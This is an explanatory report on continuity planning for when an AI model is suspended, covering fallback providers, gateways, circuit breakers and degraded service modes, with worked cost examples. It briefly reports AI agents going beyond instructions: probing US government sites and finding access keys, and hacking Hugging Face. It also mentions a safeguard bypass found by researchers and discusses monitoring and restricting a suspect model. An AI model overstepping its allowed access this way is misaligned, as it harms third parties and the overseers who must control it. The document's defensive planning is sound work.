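# Falling back to other AI providers or to people when a model is suspended

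## What is lost when an AI model is suspended, and what can replace it

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic, an American AI developer, cut off every customer from its new model Claude Fable 5, three days after releasing it. It did so because a US government order had barred foreign nationals from the model and, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time.

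The AI models discussed here are programs, trained on large amounts of text and other data, that answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out tasks of several steps by themselves. Most organisations that use a model rent access from a provider, the company that runs it, instead of holding a copy. They build the model into their own work, such as claims handling, customer service or code review. If it becomes unavailable, something else has to do that work or the work stops. Planners call the substitute a fallback and the switch to it failover. The fallback may be another provider's model, a reduced form of the service, or people.

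When a model is suspended, an organisation can lose the working practices it built around the model as well as the output of the missing hours. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* advised managers to find out which teams had built such practices around the withdrawn models, particularly for reasoning over long material, analysing code and running tasks unattended. Few teams can have done so in the three days the models were available. An organisation that has spent two years adapting its instructions, tests and staffing to one model would lose much of that adaptation, and sometimes also its confidence in the work the model had already done.

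### Outages and suspensions

An outage is an unintended technical interruption, usually lasting minutes or hours. A suspension happens when a developer, user or government deliberately withdraws a model from use. The two look alike at first to a customer whose requests fail, but they differ in cause, warning and duration, and in what they imply about past work.

What a customer can usefully do about an outage depends on its cause. After a server fault, an application can often get through by waiting a few seconds and trying again. When a model is suspended, every retry fails, and the provider's engineers may not be allowed to restore the service even if they are able to.

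Outages come without warning, but the notice given before a suspension varies. A provider may announce a suspension months ahead, or cut off access on the day it decides, as Anthropic did in June. *Total Recall*, an analysis of that episode by the advisory firm Forrester, adds that the law may forbid a vendor from giving any notice.

An outage ends with a repair, and engineers can at least roughly estimate how long that will take, whereas a suspension ends when somebody reverses a decision. *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes the customer's problem as a model that disappears "for an indefinite stretch without warning". Fable 5 came back after nineteen days, but customers had no return date to plan around when it was suspended.

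If the developer withdraws a model because it may have been behaving badly, every file it edited and every decision it prepared may need a second look, and the organisation has to find people or tools for that review while it is also replacing the model. An outage or a suspension over a contract gives no reason to distrust the model's earlier work.

### Why a model may be withdrawn

| Reason | Usual warning | What ends the interruption | Is past work in doubt? |
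|---|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | None | A repair | Only if faulty answers went out unnoticed |
| Legal order | None to months | A change in the order, or compliance with it | Not usually |
| Commercial cut-off | Weeks or months | A new agreement, if there is one | No |
| Security flaw | None to days | A fix that the developer, and perhaps a government, accepts | Where someone may have exploited the flaw |
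| Suspected misalignment | Probably none | Evidence that the model is safe, or a replacement for it | Yes |

A technical failure usually causes an outage. It leads to a suspension only when the model still responds but gives defective answers, and someone decides to take it down while engineers look for the fault.

Commercial cut-offs tend to give customers the most warning. *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (Digital Matters, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 28 August that it proposed to end access to its models inside Cursor, a coding tool, on 12 November, after SpaceX bought the tool's maker. Cursor's users therefore had about eleven weeks' notice. Developers also retire old models on a published timetable, and *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (Digital Matters, 2026) lists shutdown dates for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3. Customers still have to change models after a planned retirement,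 but they can test the successor beforehand.

Legal orders were a largely theoretical risk until June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls the Fable 5 directive the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The case also shows that the reasons for suspending a model can overlap, because the legal order followed from a security flaw. Amazon researchers had reported a way around the model's safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique before access returned.

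Misalignment, when a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend, is the hardest reason for suspension to plan for. OpenAI has come closest to suspending a model over it. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that the company's agents (models that act through software tools without step-by-step direction) went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. They found keys for developers' access to Department of Education data in one incident, and reposted public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet in another. OpenAI stopped training its latest models, said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to pause again. It also abandoned the release of a model called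 GPT-6.1 Astra. One of its executives told British MPs that the model "hadn't progressed enough with alignment", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*.

Both decisions concerned training or release, and neither took away a model that customers had already built into their work, so they are imperfect precedents for the case that matters most here. They do suggest that such a suspension would have no set repair time and would end only when the developer judged that it had met its own standard of confidence.

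### How much interruption a service can bear

Continuity planners had a vocabulary for such losses long before AI models, and most of it carries over.

An essential service is one whose interruption would seriously harm the organisation or those who depend on it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks and insurers, calls these "important business services" and expects each firm to name a fairly short list of them, all with identifiable users outside the firm. So payroll does not qualify by itself. But if a bank cannot execute a trade until its risk department clears it, the clearance is part of what has to keep working. AI models are often in the same position, because customers do not buy their output directly but a step in the service cannot go ahead without it.

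For each such service, somebody has to decide how long an interruption is tolerable. The *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines maximum tolerable downtime as the total time the system's owner is willing to accept for an interruption, considering all its effects. The PRA's equivalent, the "impact tolerance", always includes a length of time and may add a measure of volume, such as a minimum share of normal capacity. The PRA tells firms to ignore the cause and probability of the disruption when they set it. A bank that uses AI models therefore does not need to forecast what governments or developers will do to know that it can manage without automated fraud checks for, say, one day.

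The recovery time objective is the longest that one component may stay down before the damage to the rest becomes unacceptable. NIST notes that it must normally be shorter than the tolerable downtime, because staff also need time to deal with whatever piled up or went missing. *DR Capability Considerations*, from the US Medicare agency CMS, calls part of this extra time "work recovery time", the time allowed for verifying the system and its data. For example, an insurer that can tolerate 48 hours without claims decisions and needs 12 hours for checks must have its fallback running within 36 hours. If the model is under suspicion and a review of last month's decisions takes five days, the insurer will exceed its limit even with an instant failover, unless it can safely handle new claims before the review is finished.

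Standby describes how ready the replacement is. CMS's *DR Key Concepts and Definitions* distinguishes hot sites, which are fully equipped and can take over immediately, from warm sites, which have some of the equipment, and cold sites, which have little beyond space, power and connections. By analogy, a second provider's model is hot if it already handles a tenth of the requests, warm if the organisation has tested it but does not use it, and cold if it is only named in a planning document. People's readiness varies in the same way, from those who do some of the work every day, to those who have trained for it, to those who have done it only once. Readiness costs money, and NIST advises balancing the cost of an interruption against the cost of recovering quickly.

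Suspension fits this scheme poorly in two ways. First, a suspension has no upper limit, whereas US federal continuity plans aim to restore essential functions within 12 hours and sustain them at another site for up to 30 days. A fallback that works for a weekend may not work for three months. Second, continuity planning generally treats interruption as the harm to avoid. The PRA allows for an exception where a firm cannot be sure of the integrity of the underlying data, because continuing a service may then do more damage than suspending it. A possibly misaligned model creates much the same doubt, so somebody has to compare the harm of stopping with the harm of continuing.

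### When suspension pays

That comparison can be put in simple terms. Let *p* be the probability that the suspect model causes some loss *L* over the period in question, *q* the probability that its fallback causes the same loss, and *C* the cost of switching. Keeping the model carries an expected loss of *pL*. Replacing it carries *qL* + *C*. Suspension therefore pays when

(*p* − *q*)*L* > *C*.

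If a suspect model has a 5% chance (*p*) of causing a £10 million loss (*L*), keeping it costs £500,000 in expectation. Switching to a fallback costs £200,000 (*C*), or 2% of the loss. If the fallback has a 2.5% chance (*q*) of causing the same loss, its expected loss is £250,000 and the total with the switch is £450,000, so suspension is justified. At *q* = 3.5%, the total rises to £550,000 and keeping the model is cheaper. The break-even point is *q* = *p* − *C*/*L* = 3%.

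An organisation with no fallback can still stop the work. This reduces *q* to zero, but *C* becomes the value of all the work left undone. If that is £600,000, stopping costs more than the £500,000 at risk, so the model stays in use. The evidence against the model is the same in all these cases, so the replacement determines whether the person responsible can justify acting on a suspicion. A fallback therefore matters for safety as well as convenience, because without one the evidence has to be considerably stronger before anyone switches the model off.

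The switching cost *C* includes lower quality, delay, the work of adapting instructions and tests, and legal checks, as well as the price of another subscription. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to review customer commitments, data restrictions, validation procedures and sector rules before they reroute work to a substitute, and to record which substitute they used. If *q* equals *p*, no switching cost is low enough to justify the suspension. Anthropic, which is an interested party, argued something close to this when it reported that every other model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration behind the June order.

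The arithmetic simplifies in ways that matter in practice. When misalignment is suspected, *p* is a judgement based on a few odd incidents, not a measurement. If the plausible range is 2% to 8%, a fallback with *q* = 2.5% is worse than the suspect model at the low end and clearly worth switching to at the high end. A decision-maker willing to act on averages can use the midpoint, but a short suspension may also give time to learn which end is closer to the truth, and the inequality leaves out that benefit. The two probabilities are also not independent. An incident that makes one model look worse may reveal a weakness in methods that its rivals also use, in which case *p* and *q* rise together and the case for switching hardly changes.

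The decision also depends on who bears the loss. If the organisation would pay only half of the £10 million and outsiders the rest, switching to the better fallback would save it an expected £125,000 but still cost it £200,000. It would therefore keep the model, although everyone taken together would be £50,000 better off if it switched. Financial regulators try to correct for this. The PRA has firms consider knock-on effects on counterparties and the wider economy. The Financial Conduct Authority's definition of impact tolerance, which Mazars' *Operational resilience* presents alongside the PRA's, refers to intolerable harm to a firm's clients. Counting outsiders' losses does not always favour suspension, because outsiders also bear part of *C*, as when a patient waits a week for a human to read a scan.

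The inequality also includes only one kind of loss. A fallback will have different failings. For example, tired staff working through a backlog may never leak a database, but they will misread forms. A fuller comparison would add up every loss on each side.

### The positions, and where they part

Some advocate being able to move an organisation's work to another company's model at short notice; Forrester asks for "fallback models tested before you need them". Others would keep essential functions going with simpler tools or at lower volume, and let the rest wait. A third group would have staff take the work back, and would limit what the organisation delegates to models so that staff remain able to do it. The three approaches can be combined. Gartner recommends ranking affected processes by how critical, autonomous and reversible they are, then sending some to an approved alternative model,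 pausing those that cannot tolerate lower quality or changed behaviour, and letting others "fail back" to humans.

Disagreement about which of these an organisation can rely on centres on five questions. Will the event that stops one provider also stop the alternative? Can work in progress continue on a different model, or must the organisation start again? Do rival models share the flaw that caused the suspension, which would leave *q* close to *p*? Can people still do the work after years of relying on a machine for it? And do organisations prepare any of these fallbacks without being required to, when they pay for the preparation but others may bear much of the loss?

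## The case for keeping a second AI provider ready

After the June suspension, Forrester advised customers to stop depending on any single frontier model, wherever it comes from. It said they should treat portability, the ability to move work between models, as a control that the organisation sets and checks. Forrester called the instinct to look for a supplier outside the United States "understandable and wrong", because a European or Chinese model is subject to another government and its export controls.

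Advocates of keeping a second provider ready point out that several companies sell models that can do much the same work, and a customer can hold accounts with more than one. If the first company's model becomes unavailable, the second company's can take over at close to full volume, which staff usually cannot. Intercom, whose customer-service agent Fin runs on other companies' models, says Fin resolves up to 70% of its customers' conversations. At that rate, a support team that normally handles 30 of every 100 conversations would have to handle all 100 if Fin stopped working, more than three times its usual load.

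Suppliers also fail for ordinary business reasons. In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched "Ed", a chatbot for students and parents. IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?* reports that by July the chatbot's maker, AllHere Education, had furloughed most of its staff and the chatbot was off. A spare model would not have helped the district, because it had bought a finished product that it could not run without AllHere. Forrester's advice therefore covers suppliers as well as an organisation's own software.

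An organisation should put a layer between its own applications and the models, test the fallback in advance, and list every workflow whose code names a specific model. An old script that produces a nightly report, for example, may name a suspended Model directly, and it will then fail even if the organisation has arranged a fallback elsewhere. Suppliers should provide a software bill of materials (a list of the components inside a product) that includes AI models, and explain how they choose models, when they change them and how they will notify customers. Forrester considers a supplier with no plan for losing its model a continuity risk in itself.

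Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), published two days before the suspension, says that a supplier can turn on a new frontier model overnight inside a product the customer has already approved. An organisation that does not ask its suppliers which models they use may pay for a second provider and still lose its helpdesk, coding tool and document search on the same day, because the suppliers of all three rely on the first provider.

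### Another host, another model or another company

Many organisations that say they have a backup have the same model on a second host. Intercom can reach Anthropic's models directly or through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and OpenAI's models through Microsoft's. Salesforce first built failover for its own agents between OpenAI's models and Microsoft's copies of them, and planned to add other providers later. This kind of redundancy takes the least work because the prompts (the written instructions that applications send to the model) can stay the same.

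Having a second host for the same model works well against technical faults. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, an engineer's account, cites a 2025 fault that sent requests for one Claude model to the wrong servers. At its worst, it affected 16% of those requests on Anthropic's own platform but only 0.18% on Amazon's. A second host did not help against the June order, because Amazon revoked access to Fable 5 for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request.

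Switching to a different model from the same company did help in June. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, a software vendor's report on its own response, describes how the vendor moved every customer workflow from Fable 5 to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, and claims that nobody lost any time. That was possible because the order covered only two models. A commercial cut-off would normally remove access to all of a company's models. In a case of suspected misalignment, the developer might withdraw only one model, but if it trained its others by similar methods, customers would have reason to doubt those too. Only another company's model would be a usable fallback in all of these cases, though it may share the flaw.

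### A failover, step by step

Suppose an insurer's claims software sends a request to its usual model and gets no answer. The request went through a gateway, a program that accepts requests in one format and passes them to any of several providers. Pandey and Singh (2026), who work for a gateway company, name LiteLLM, Portkey and OpenRouter as examples in *ContinuityBench*.

The gateway first has to detect the failure. If no error message arrives, it needs a timeout, a limit on how long it waits. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms and setting the limit to match. For a rate of one in 1,000, the limit is the time within which 999 of 1,000 normal requests finish. Setting a limit is harder with AI models than with most services, because a long answer can take minutes even when nothing is wrong. LiteLLM's *Router* lets engineers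 set a separate limit for answers that arrive piece by piece. Its example allows 30 seconds for those and five minutes for calls in general.

Error messages can also be misleading. The code 429 normally means that a customer has sent too many requests and should wait. According to Tech Trenches, OpenAI's coding service returned it for about fifty minutes on 2 June because of a fault in OpenAI's rate limiter, so customers who followed the usual rule would have waited needlessly.

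Next, the gateway tries again. It should wait longer after each attempt, for example one second, then two, then four, up to a maximum. It should also add a random amount of time, called jitter, to each wait so that thousands of clients that failed together don't all retry at once and overload the service again. Only one layer of the system should retry. In Amazon's example, five layers that each try three times multiply the load on the last one by 3⁵, or 243. Pandey and Singh found that badly timed retries could lock customers out of the fallback.

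If the failures continue, a circuit breaker stops the calls. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states. While the breaker is closed, requests pass through and it counts recent failures. It opens when these exceed a threshold. Every request then fails immediately without reaching the broken service, so the gateway can send it elsewhere. After a set time the breaker becomes half-open and lets a few trial requests through. It closes if they succeed and opens again if any fails. Microsoft (2025) lists settings in which the breaker opens when 10% of calls fail, provided there have been at least 100 calls in 30 seconds, and tries the service again after five seconds. Amazon prefers to cap the number of retries, because breakers give a system a second mode of behaviour that is difficult to test and can delay its recovery.

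The timer suits an outage, but it is dangerous when an organisation suspends a model for suspected misalignment. If the provider is still serving the model, requests succeed and the breaker never opens by itself. Microsoft's design lets an administrator force it open, but this restarts the timer. When the timer runs out, the breaker sends live work to the suspect model, receives well-formed answers and closes. The organisation therefore has to remove the model from the gateway's list and revoke its access to files and tools, which agents already running may otherwise keep using.

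Routing the request to the substitute can take milliseconds or most of an hour, depending on where engineers have recorded the choice of model. GitLab's *AI Gateway*, the software company's guide for its engineers, explains that the default model for each feature is part of the deployed software, so changing it normally requires a new deployment, which takes 30 to 60 minutes. GitLab added a setting that overrides the default without a code change. With LiteLLM, the application requests an alias such as "claims-model", and the gateway's configuration determines which real model that means.

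The gateway then has to translate the conversation into the second provider's format. In ContinuityBench, a conversation arrives in OpenAI's format as a list of messages, and an adapter for Anthropic's models takes the standing instructions out of the list and relabels the speakers. Tool definitions, which list the functions a model can call and the information each one needs, require similar conversion. Even after conversion, the second model may behave differently. For example, a tool description that reliably led the first model to look up a policy before approving a payment may not lead the second to do so.

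Some requests are unsafe to resend because, as Amazon points out, a request can take effect even if it times out. The first model may have issued a payment just before the connection failed. The usual protection is to give each action an identifier and have the payment system ignore repeats. When there are two models, the claims software should create the identifier itself, because the second model may word or divide the action differently, and the payment system would then treat it as new.

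The next step is to check the substitute model's output. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) shows that a gateway can garble a model's instructions to its tools while still reporting success, so a success code is weak evidence that the output is intact. The insurer can automatically reject any decision that lacks a policy number or exceeds the insured sum, run a fixed set of test claims through the substitute every hour, and have an adjuster read a sample of its decisions.

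After an outage, the breaker can switch back to the original model automatically. When a model returns after a dispute about its safety, it is better to let customers decide when to switch back, as Cosmic did after the June suspension by leaving them on Opus 4.8 until they chose to return. Fable 5 came back with a new filter, so tests it had passed before 12 June could not establish how it would perform in July. A cautious insurer would rerun those tests, send the model 5% of its claims, and increase the share as results came in.

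### How ready the second provider should be

LiteLLM's documentation shows how to keep a second provider in regular use by splitting requests nine to one between two models. An organisation that does this can find faults in the second route during normal operation. This adds little cost, because the organisation would have paid a provider to process those requests anyway. But the second-choice model answers a tenth of requests, and a failover multiplies that provider's load by ten, so the organisation needs a contract that allows for the increase.

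Other organisations keep a second model tested but idle. Assembled, which makes customer-support software, reports in *Your LLM provider will go down, but you don’t have to* that automatic fallbacks cut its switching time from more than five minutes to hundreds of milliseconds. Evaluating prompts across providers added 20–30% to the time it spent developing them. To limit the extra work, Assembled doesn't have people fully evaluate the fallback's prompts. This is reasonable if the fallback runs for minutes at a time, but doubtful if it has to run for months.

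These are a company's own figures, and switching providers can take longer in practice. Intercom had another provider to move to, but its agent was still slow or returned errors for 18 minutes during a provider's fault in June 2025, according to the status notice copied in IsDown's *Outage in Intercom US* (2025).

The least prepared organisations have an account with a second provider and nothing else. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) gives the best available indication of how long they would need to switch. VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working application during the past year. Among those, 70% reported at least a few weeks of engineering beyond the change of model itself, and 36% reported more than a month. Only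 13% found the switch almost effortless.

Most of these changes were presumably planned, and a company in an emergency would put more people on the job and accept rougher results. But 45% of those who had swapped models said either that performance fell and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the old model, which would be impossible if that model were suspended.

| State of the second provider | Continuing cost | Likely time to switch | Main weakness |
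|---|---|---|---|
| Carries part of the live work | Two sets of prompts and tests; a second-choice model for some users | Seconds to minutes | Too little capacity for the full load |
| Tested but idle | Two sets of prompts and tests; regular drills | Seconds if automatic, up to an hour if engineers must redeploy | Tests go out of date |
| Under contract only | Legal work and any minimum fee | Weeks | The model may prove unsuitable |

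The insurer from the previous section had 36 hours to get its fallback running. That was enough time if it kept an idle second model, but not if it only had a contract with a second provider.

### What has to move with the work

A gateway makes the model easy to replace, but much of what an organisation has built around it must be adapted separately. This includes prompts, which engineers adjust over months to suit one model, and the harness, the code that gives the model its instructions and controls which tools it can call. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document-storage company Box, told VentureBeat that the harness affects results more than the choice among leading models does. Box therefore tests models and harnesses in combination. An organisation that keeps a second model ready may also need a second harness.

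Evaluation sets, which are collections of test cases with rules for scoring the answers, are easier to move and more valuable in a crisis, because they show within hours whether a substitute is good enough. The scoring should not depend on the model that may need replacing. Many teams have one model grade another's answers. If the grader comes from the suspended provider, the organisation loses both its model and its means of judging a replacement. If the provider suspects misalignment, the old grades are also in doubt.

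Fine-tuning, which is further training on an organisation's own examples, does not carry over to another model. Ren Zhang, who leads AI products at PayPal, told VentureBeat that the company decided to do less of it, partly because it had to be repeated for each new model. An organisation that still needs fine-tuning should at least keep its examples in a form that another provider can use, and find out in advance how long it takes to fine-tune the backup model.

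An organisation planning to switch providers can easily overlook its stored embeddings. Search systems often keep each passage of a document as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Embeddings from different models are not comparable, so a system cannot use a question encoded by the new model to search passages encoded by the old one. The organisation has to encode its archive again, which takes about 28 hours for ten million passages at 100 passages a second. It can avoid the wait by maintaining a second index for the backup model, or by running an embedding model on its own machines.

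Each model needs its own permissions. If the substitute uses the first model's accounts and passwords, investigators will not be able to tell from the logs which model did what, and they will need to know that if the first one was misbehaving. In IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*, Joanna Chen, head of security at the password-manager company Dashlane, advises organisations to isolate data before any transition and know where their secrets are. These steps also limit what a hurried switch can expose to the new provider.

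Data agreements may change with the model even when the provider stays the same. Anthropic required 30-day retention of all Fable 5 traffic, which, as Forrester pointed out, overrode the no-retention agreements customers had negotiated. A hospital that relied on such an agreement could not simply have moved patient records to the newer model. Lawyers need to approve the second provider's terms before a suspension, since their review could easily take longer than the engineering.

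### Models that an organisation runs itself

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. An organisation that runs one of these open-weight models on its own machines has a copy that no provider can switch off remotely. Forrester recommends exploring this option, and Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security suggested to IT Brew that companies consider a mix of frontier, older and open-weight models. TrueFoundry, a gateway vendor, shows a self-hosted model as the last resort in its chain of fallbacks.

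Keeping control of the backup model requires expensive hardware. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes, which fills five 80-gigabyte AI processors and leaves no memory for handling requests. A second copy in case of breakdown doubles that. Apart from electricity, hardware bought for an emergency costs as much when idle as when busy, and somebody has to maintain it. Renting processors only when needed is cheaper but makes the organisation dependent on a cloud company again, although this dependence is milder because the organisation can move the same weights to another cloud.

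The other drawback is that the best open-weight models are generally less capable than the best closed ones. How much this matters depends on the task. An engineering executive at Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, told VentureBeat that the company uses smaller, tuned models for repeated, well-defined jobs, such as matching freelancers to clients, and larger models for open-ended work. PayPal found in internal tests that fine-tuning a smaller model for its shopping agent improved accuracy, but not enough. A small drop in accuracy can also create much more work. If the usual model gets 95% of claims right and the self-hosted one gets 85%, the number of errors triples, and so does the work of correcting them.

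Self-hosting has a further drawback if the model turns out to be misaligned. No developer can withdraw a self-hosted copy, which protects the organisation from a provider's decision to suspend the model but also leaves the organisation to learn of any safety problem, judge it and stop the model itself.

### Whether a second provider repays its cost

Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, doubts that redundancy across models is always worth having. After a Claude outage on 2 June, it recommended simpler measures first and warned that a second model adds engineering work and gives different results. An organisation needs tests for every model it might use and has to keep running them. Thoughtworks suggested using another host for the same model as one way to avoid this extra testing. The organisation also has to secure any gateway it uses to switch between models. Tech Trenches reports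 that in October attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, one such gateway, that stole credentials.

For outages, Thoughtworks is probably right about most organisations. Interruptions are short, a second host covers many of them, and a few hours of lost work may cost less than months of duplicate testing. But the alternative it suggests fails when a model is deliberately withdrawn, as Amazon's customers found ten days later. Tech Trenches concedes that keeping a second model family ready means tuning prompts for both families, testing on both and paying for a second contract. It still considers a second family that already passes the organisation's tests the only defence.

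The June suspension is weak evidence for either side, because few companies had built anything on the withdrawn models and an older Anthropic model remained available. Forrester warns that the next suspension may come later in a model's life, after customers have come to depend on it.

Whether the expense is justified depends on how often suspensions happen and how much an unprepared switch costs. Suppose that preparation costs £60,000 a year and reduces the cost of switching from £200,000 to £20,000. It saves £180,000 per suspension, so it pays for itself if the organisation expects more than one suspension every three years. If the unprepared switch also stops a service for four weeks at £100,000 a week, the saving rises to £580,000 and one suspension in nearly ten years is enough. The organisation would also spend part of the £60,000 anyway, because almost half of the companies in VentureBeat's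 survey had changed models within a year, and the tests and clean interfaces that make a suspension bearable also make an upgrade quick.

This calculation leaves out suspensions that would happen only because a second provider is ready. In the earlier example, the possible loss is £10 million and the fallback has a 2.5% chance of causing it. If switching costs £200,000, replacing the suspect model makes sense only when the person responsible puts its risk above 4.5%. If switching costs £20,000, the threshold falls to 2.7%, and the evidence may justify an estimate above that before the model has done any damage.

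## The case for running a reduced service

A second provider's model lets an organisation keep its whole service going. Advocates of a reduced service would instead have it decide in advance which functions people most depend on, and plan to keep only those running. Engineers call this graceful degradation, and they call each planned reduced version of the service a degraded mode. Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation* defines graceful degradation as designing a system to keep working under high load, possibly with lower performance or accuracy.

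Large websites have long reduced their service under heavy load. When demand is too high, Google Search looks through a smaller part of its index, according to Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*. *Defcon* (Meza, Gowda and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Meta, Facebook's owner, that turns off individual features while the software is running. One switch, for example, makes the site list comments by date instead of ranking them with a model. On 27 October 2022, an unexpected surge brought Facebook close to overload. Staff switched off one group of features at about 6:35 a.m. and another forty minutes later. The site stayed up, and they restored everything at around eight.

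A reduced service is easier to test than a full substitute because it is smaller. An organisation can build much of it from software it already owns, such as a search index or payment rules, which no provider or government can withdraw. If the organisation distrusts a model but can still use it, it can keep the model running while removing its ability to do damage.

Meta and Google were planning for too much demand. Suspending a model instead removes the capacity to meet demand, but it soon causes much the same problem, because the cases the model used to handle pile up for a small number of people.

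### One insurer, six levels

Suppose the insurer from the earlier sections receives 1,000 claims a day, and its AI agent reads them, decides them and pays them. Its plan for running with less might look like this:

| Mode | What continues | Who authorises it | What customers hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older or smaller model | The agent reads and decides claims, but pays only those under £1,000 by itself | Duty incident manager | Larger claims will take longer |
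| Drafts only | The agent reads claims and recommends decisions; adjusters decide and pay | Duty incident manager | A person is deciding every claim, so expect a delay |
| Fixed rules | Rules pay simple claims, keyword search answers questions, and adjusters take what they can of the rest | Duty incident manager, using rules the claims director has approved | Simple claims are going ahead and others will wait for an adjuster |
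| Urgent cases first | Adjusters decide urgent claims; every other claim joins a queue | Claims director | How to report an emergency, and when to expect news of other claims |
| Queue only | The insurer accepts and dates claims but decides none | Claims director | The claim has arrived and its date counts |
| Stop | An emergency telephone line | Chief executive | The website is not taking claims, and the insurer has extended its deadlines |

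Meta divides the authority in a similar way. During an emergency, an incident manager chooses from options that staff agreed beforehand. The engineers for each product write a plain summary of what each level affects, which communications staff can use to answer customers and journalists. With such a summary, the insurer's duty manager could drop a level at three in the morning without writing a notice. If someone removes the agent's powers for safety reasons, restoring them should require someone more senior.

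### What each mode gives up

Falling back to an older or smaller model preserves the most service. It does the same work with more mistakes, so the insurer limits what it may pay on its own. Cosmic took this route in June when it moved its Fable 5 users to Opus 4.8. *JW-ASTClaw* (2026) describes a longer chain of fallbacks for a solar telescope in China. Normally a remote model advises on observations. If the network fails, the system produces simple data summaries and is meant to use a smaller model on a local machine. If that fails too, the telescope's original rule-based software takes over, and after that people observe manually. The developers had not yet benchmarked the local model at the station because they were still waiting for hardware.

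Drafting without permission to act is slower. If the insurer's adjusters can check 600 drafts a day, the backlog grows by 400 claims a day. If the insurer handles claims in order of arrival and applies its 48-hour limit to each one, claims that arrive after the third day will miss the limit.

Fixed rules can't replace judgement, so they can settle perhaps 300 simple claims a day, such as those for broken windscreens, and leave 700 for adjusters. Adjusters working without drafts might decide 200 of those. Any claim that needs an adjuster and arrives after the first 19 hours would then wait more than 48 hours. Similarly, keyword search finds the relevant policy document but leaves the customer to interpret it. Thoughtworks recommends switching to keyword search when AI search fails, with a gentle notice that the advanced features are temporarily offline.

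How much quality a service loses by running on rules alone depends on what the model was adding. *SIGMA* (2026) simulated a traffic controller that uses priorities from a language model and runs without them when the model fails. The controller kept working, but its performance fell further as failures became more frequent. A few failures hardly change average performance, but during a suspension the model fails every time, so the insurer should judge its rules by how they perform alone.

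An insurer that relies on rules would also settle easy claims before important ones. It would pay for a windscreen the same day while a family with a flooded house waited for an adjuster. Serving urgent cases first corrects this but makes everyone else wait. If 80 claims a day are urgent, adjusters can decide them all and spend the rest of their time reviewing what the agent did before its suspension. The agent used to read the claims, so the insurer needs another way to identify urgent ones. It could start with a question on the form, such as whether the home is fit to live in.

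Queueing work during a suspension causes delays that continue after the suspension ends. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* recommends holding customers' changes in a queue while the main database is down and answering their enquiries from read-only copies. The insurer's customers could likewise file new claims and look up old ones. But ten days under fixed rules would leave 5,000 claims waiting. If the agent then returned and handled 1,500 claims a day while 1,000 new ones arrived, it would need another ten days to clear the backlog. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* suggests serving the newest requests first in some overloaded systems, because a person whose search has stalled for ten seconds has probably given up. This would be a bad rule for insurance, because the people who have waited longest still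 need their money.

The insurer should stop the service when it cannot record claims safely or cannot rely on its policy data. Google advises that overloaded servers should refuse requests early, using few resources. For the insurer, this means telling customers, before they upload any photographs, that the website is closed.

### Lost models and distrusted models

If a provider has withdrawn the model, the insurer cannot use it to write drafts and must find another model or choose a mode that needs none. If the model still works but the insurer suspects it is misaligned, every mode is technically possible, and the insurer has to decide which ones limit the harm. An older model from the same family can replace a withdrawn one, but it may have the same flaw. Removing the agent's power to make payments limits the harm even if the flaw remains.

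In the earlier arithmetic, a suspect model had a 5% chance of causing a £10 million loss, or £500,000 in expectation. Suppose most of that loss could happen only through payments, and an agent restricted to drafts could cause at most £1 million of damage, for example by leaking medical files. The expected loss falls to £50,000, although the model itself is no safer. The expected cost of switching to another provider's model was £450,000, including the switch itself. Restricting the agent is the better choice if it costs less than £400,000 in delays and adjusters' time. It also doesn't depend on finding a rival model without the flaw.

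OpenAI used a restriction of this kind after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately paused use of its frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored code execution in a more limited and secure form, then examined each workload before letting it resume. Some workloads needed further changes first. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products continued, so the case shows how to restrict a suspect model but not how customers would respond to such a restriction.

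When OpenAI's monitoring identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The insurer could give its duty manager the same rule, so that unresolved doubt is enough to move the agent to drafts. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers.

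When the concern is misalignment, it makes more sense to cut the agent's powers broadly at once and restore them one at a time, as OpenAI did, than to cut them gradually. On the morning of the surge, Meta's staff could reduce the service in steps because the load on the servers showed them whether to go further. An organisation has no comparable measure of misalignment, since a week without incidents may mean only that the model had no opportunity to misbehave or that nobody noticed.

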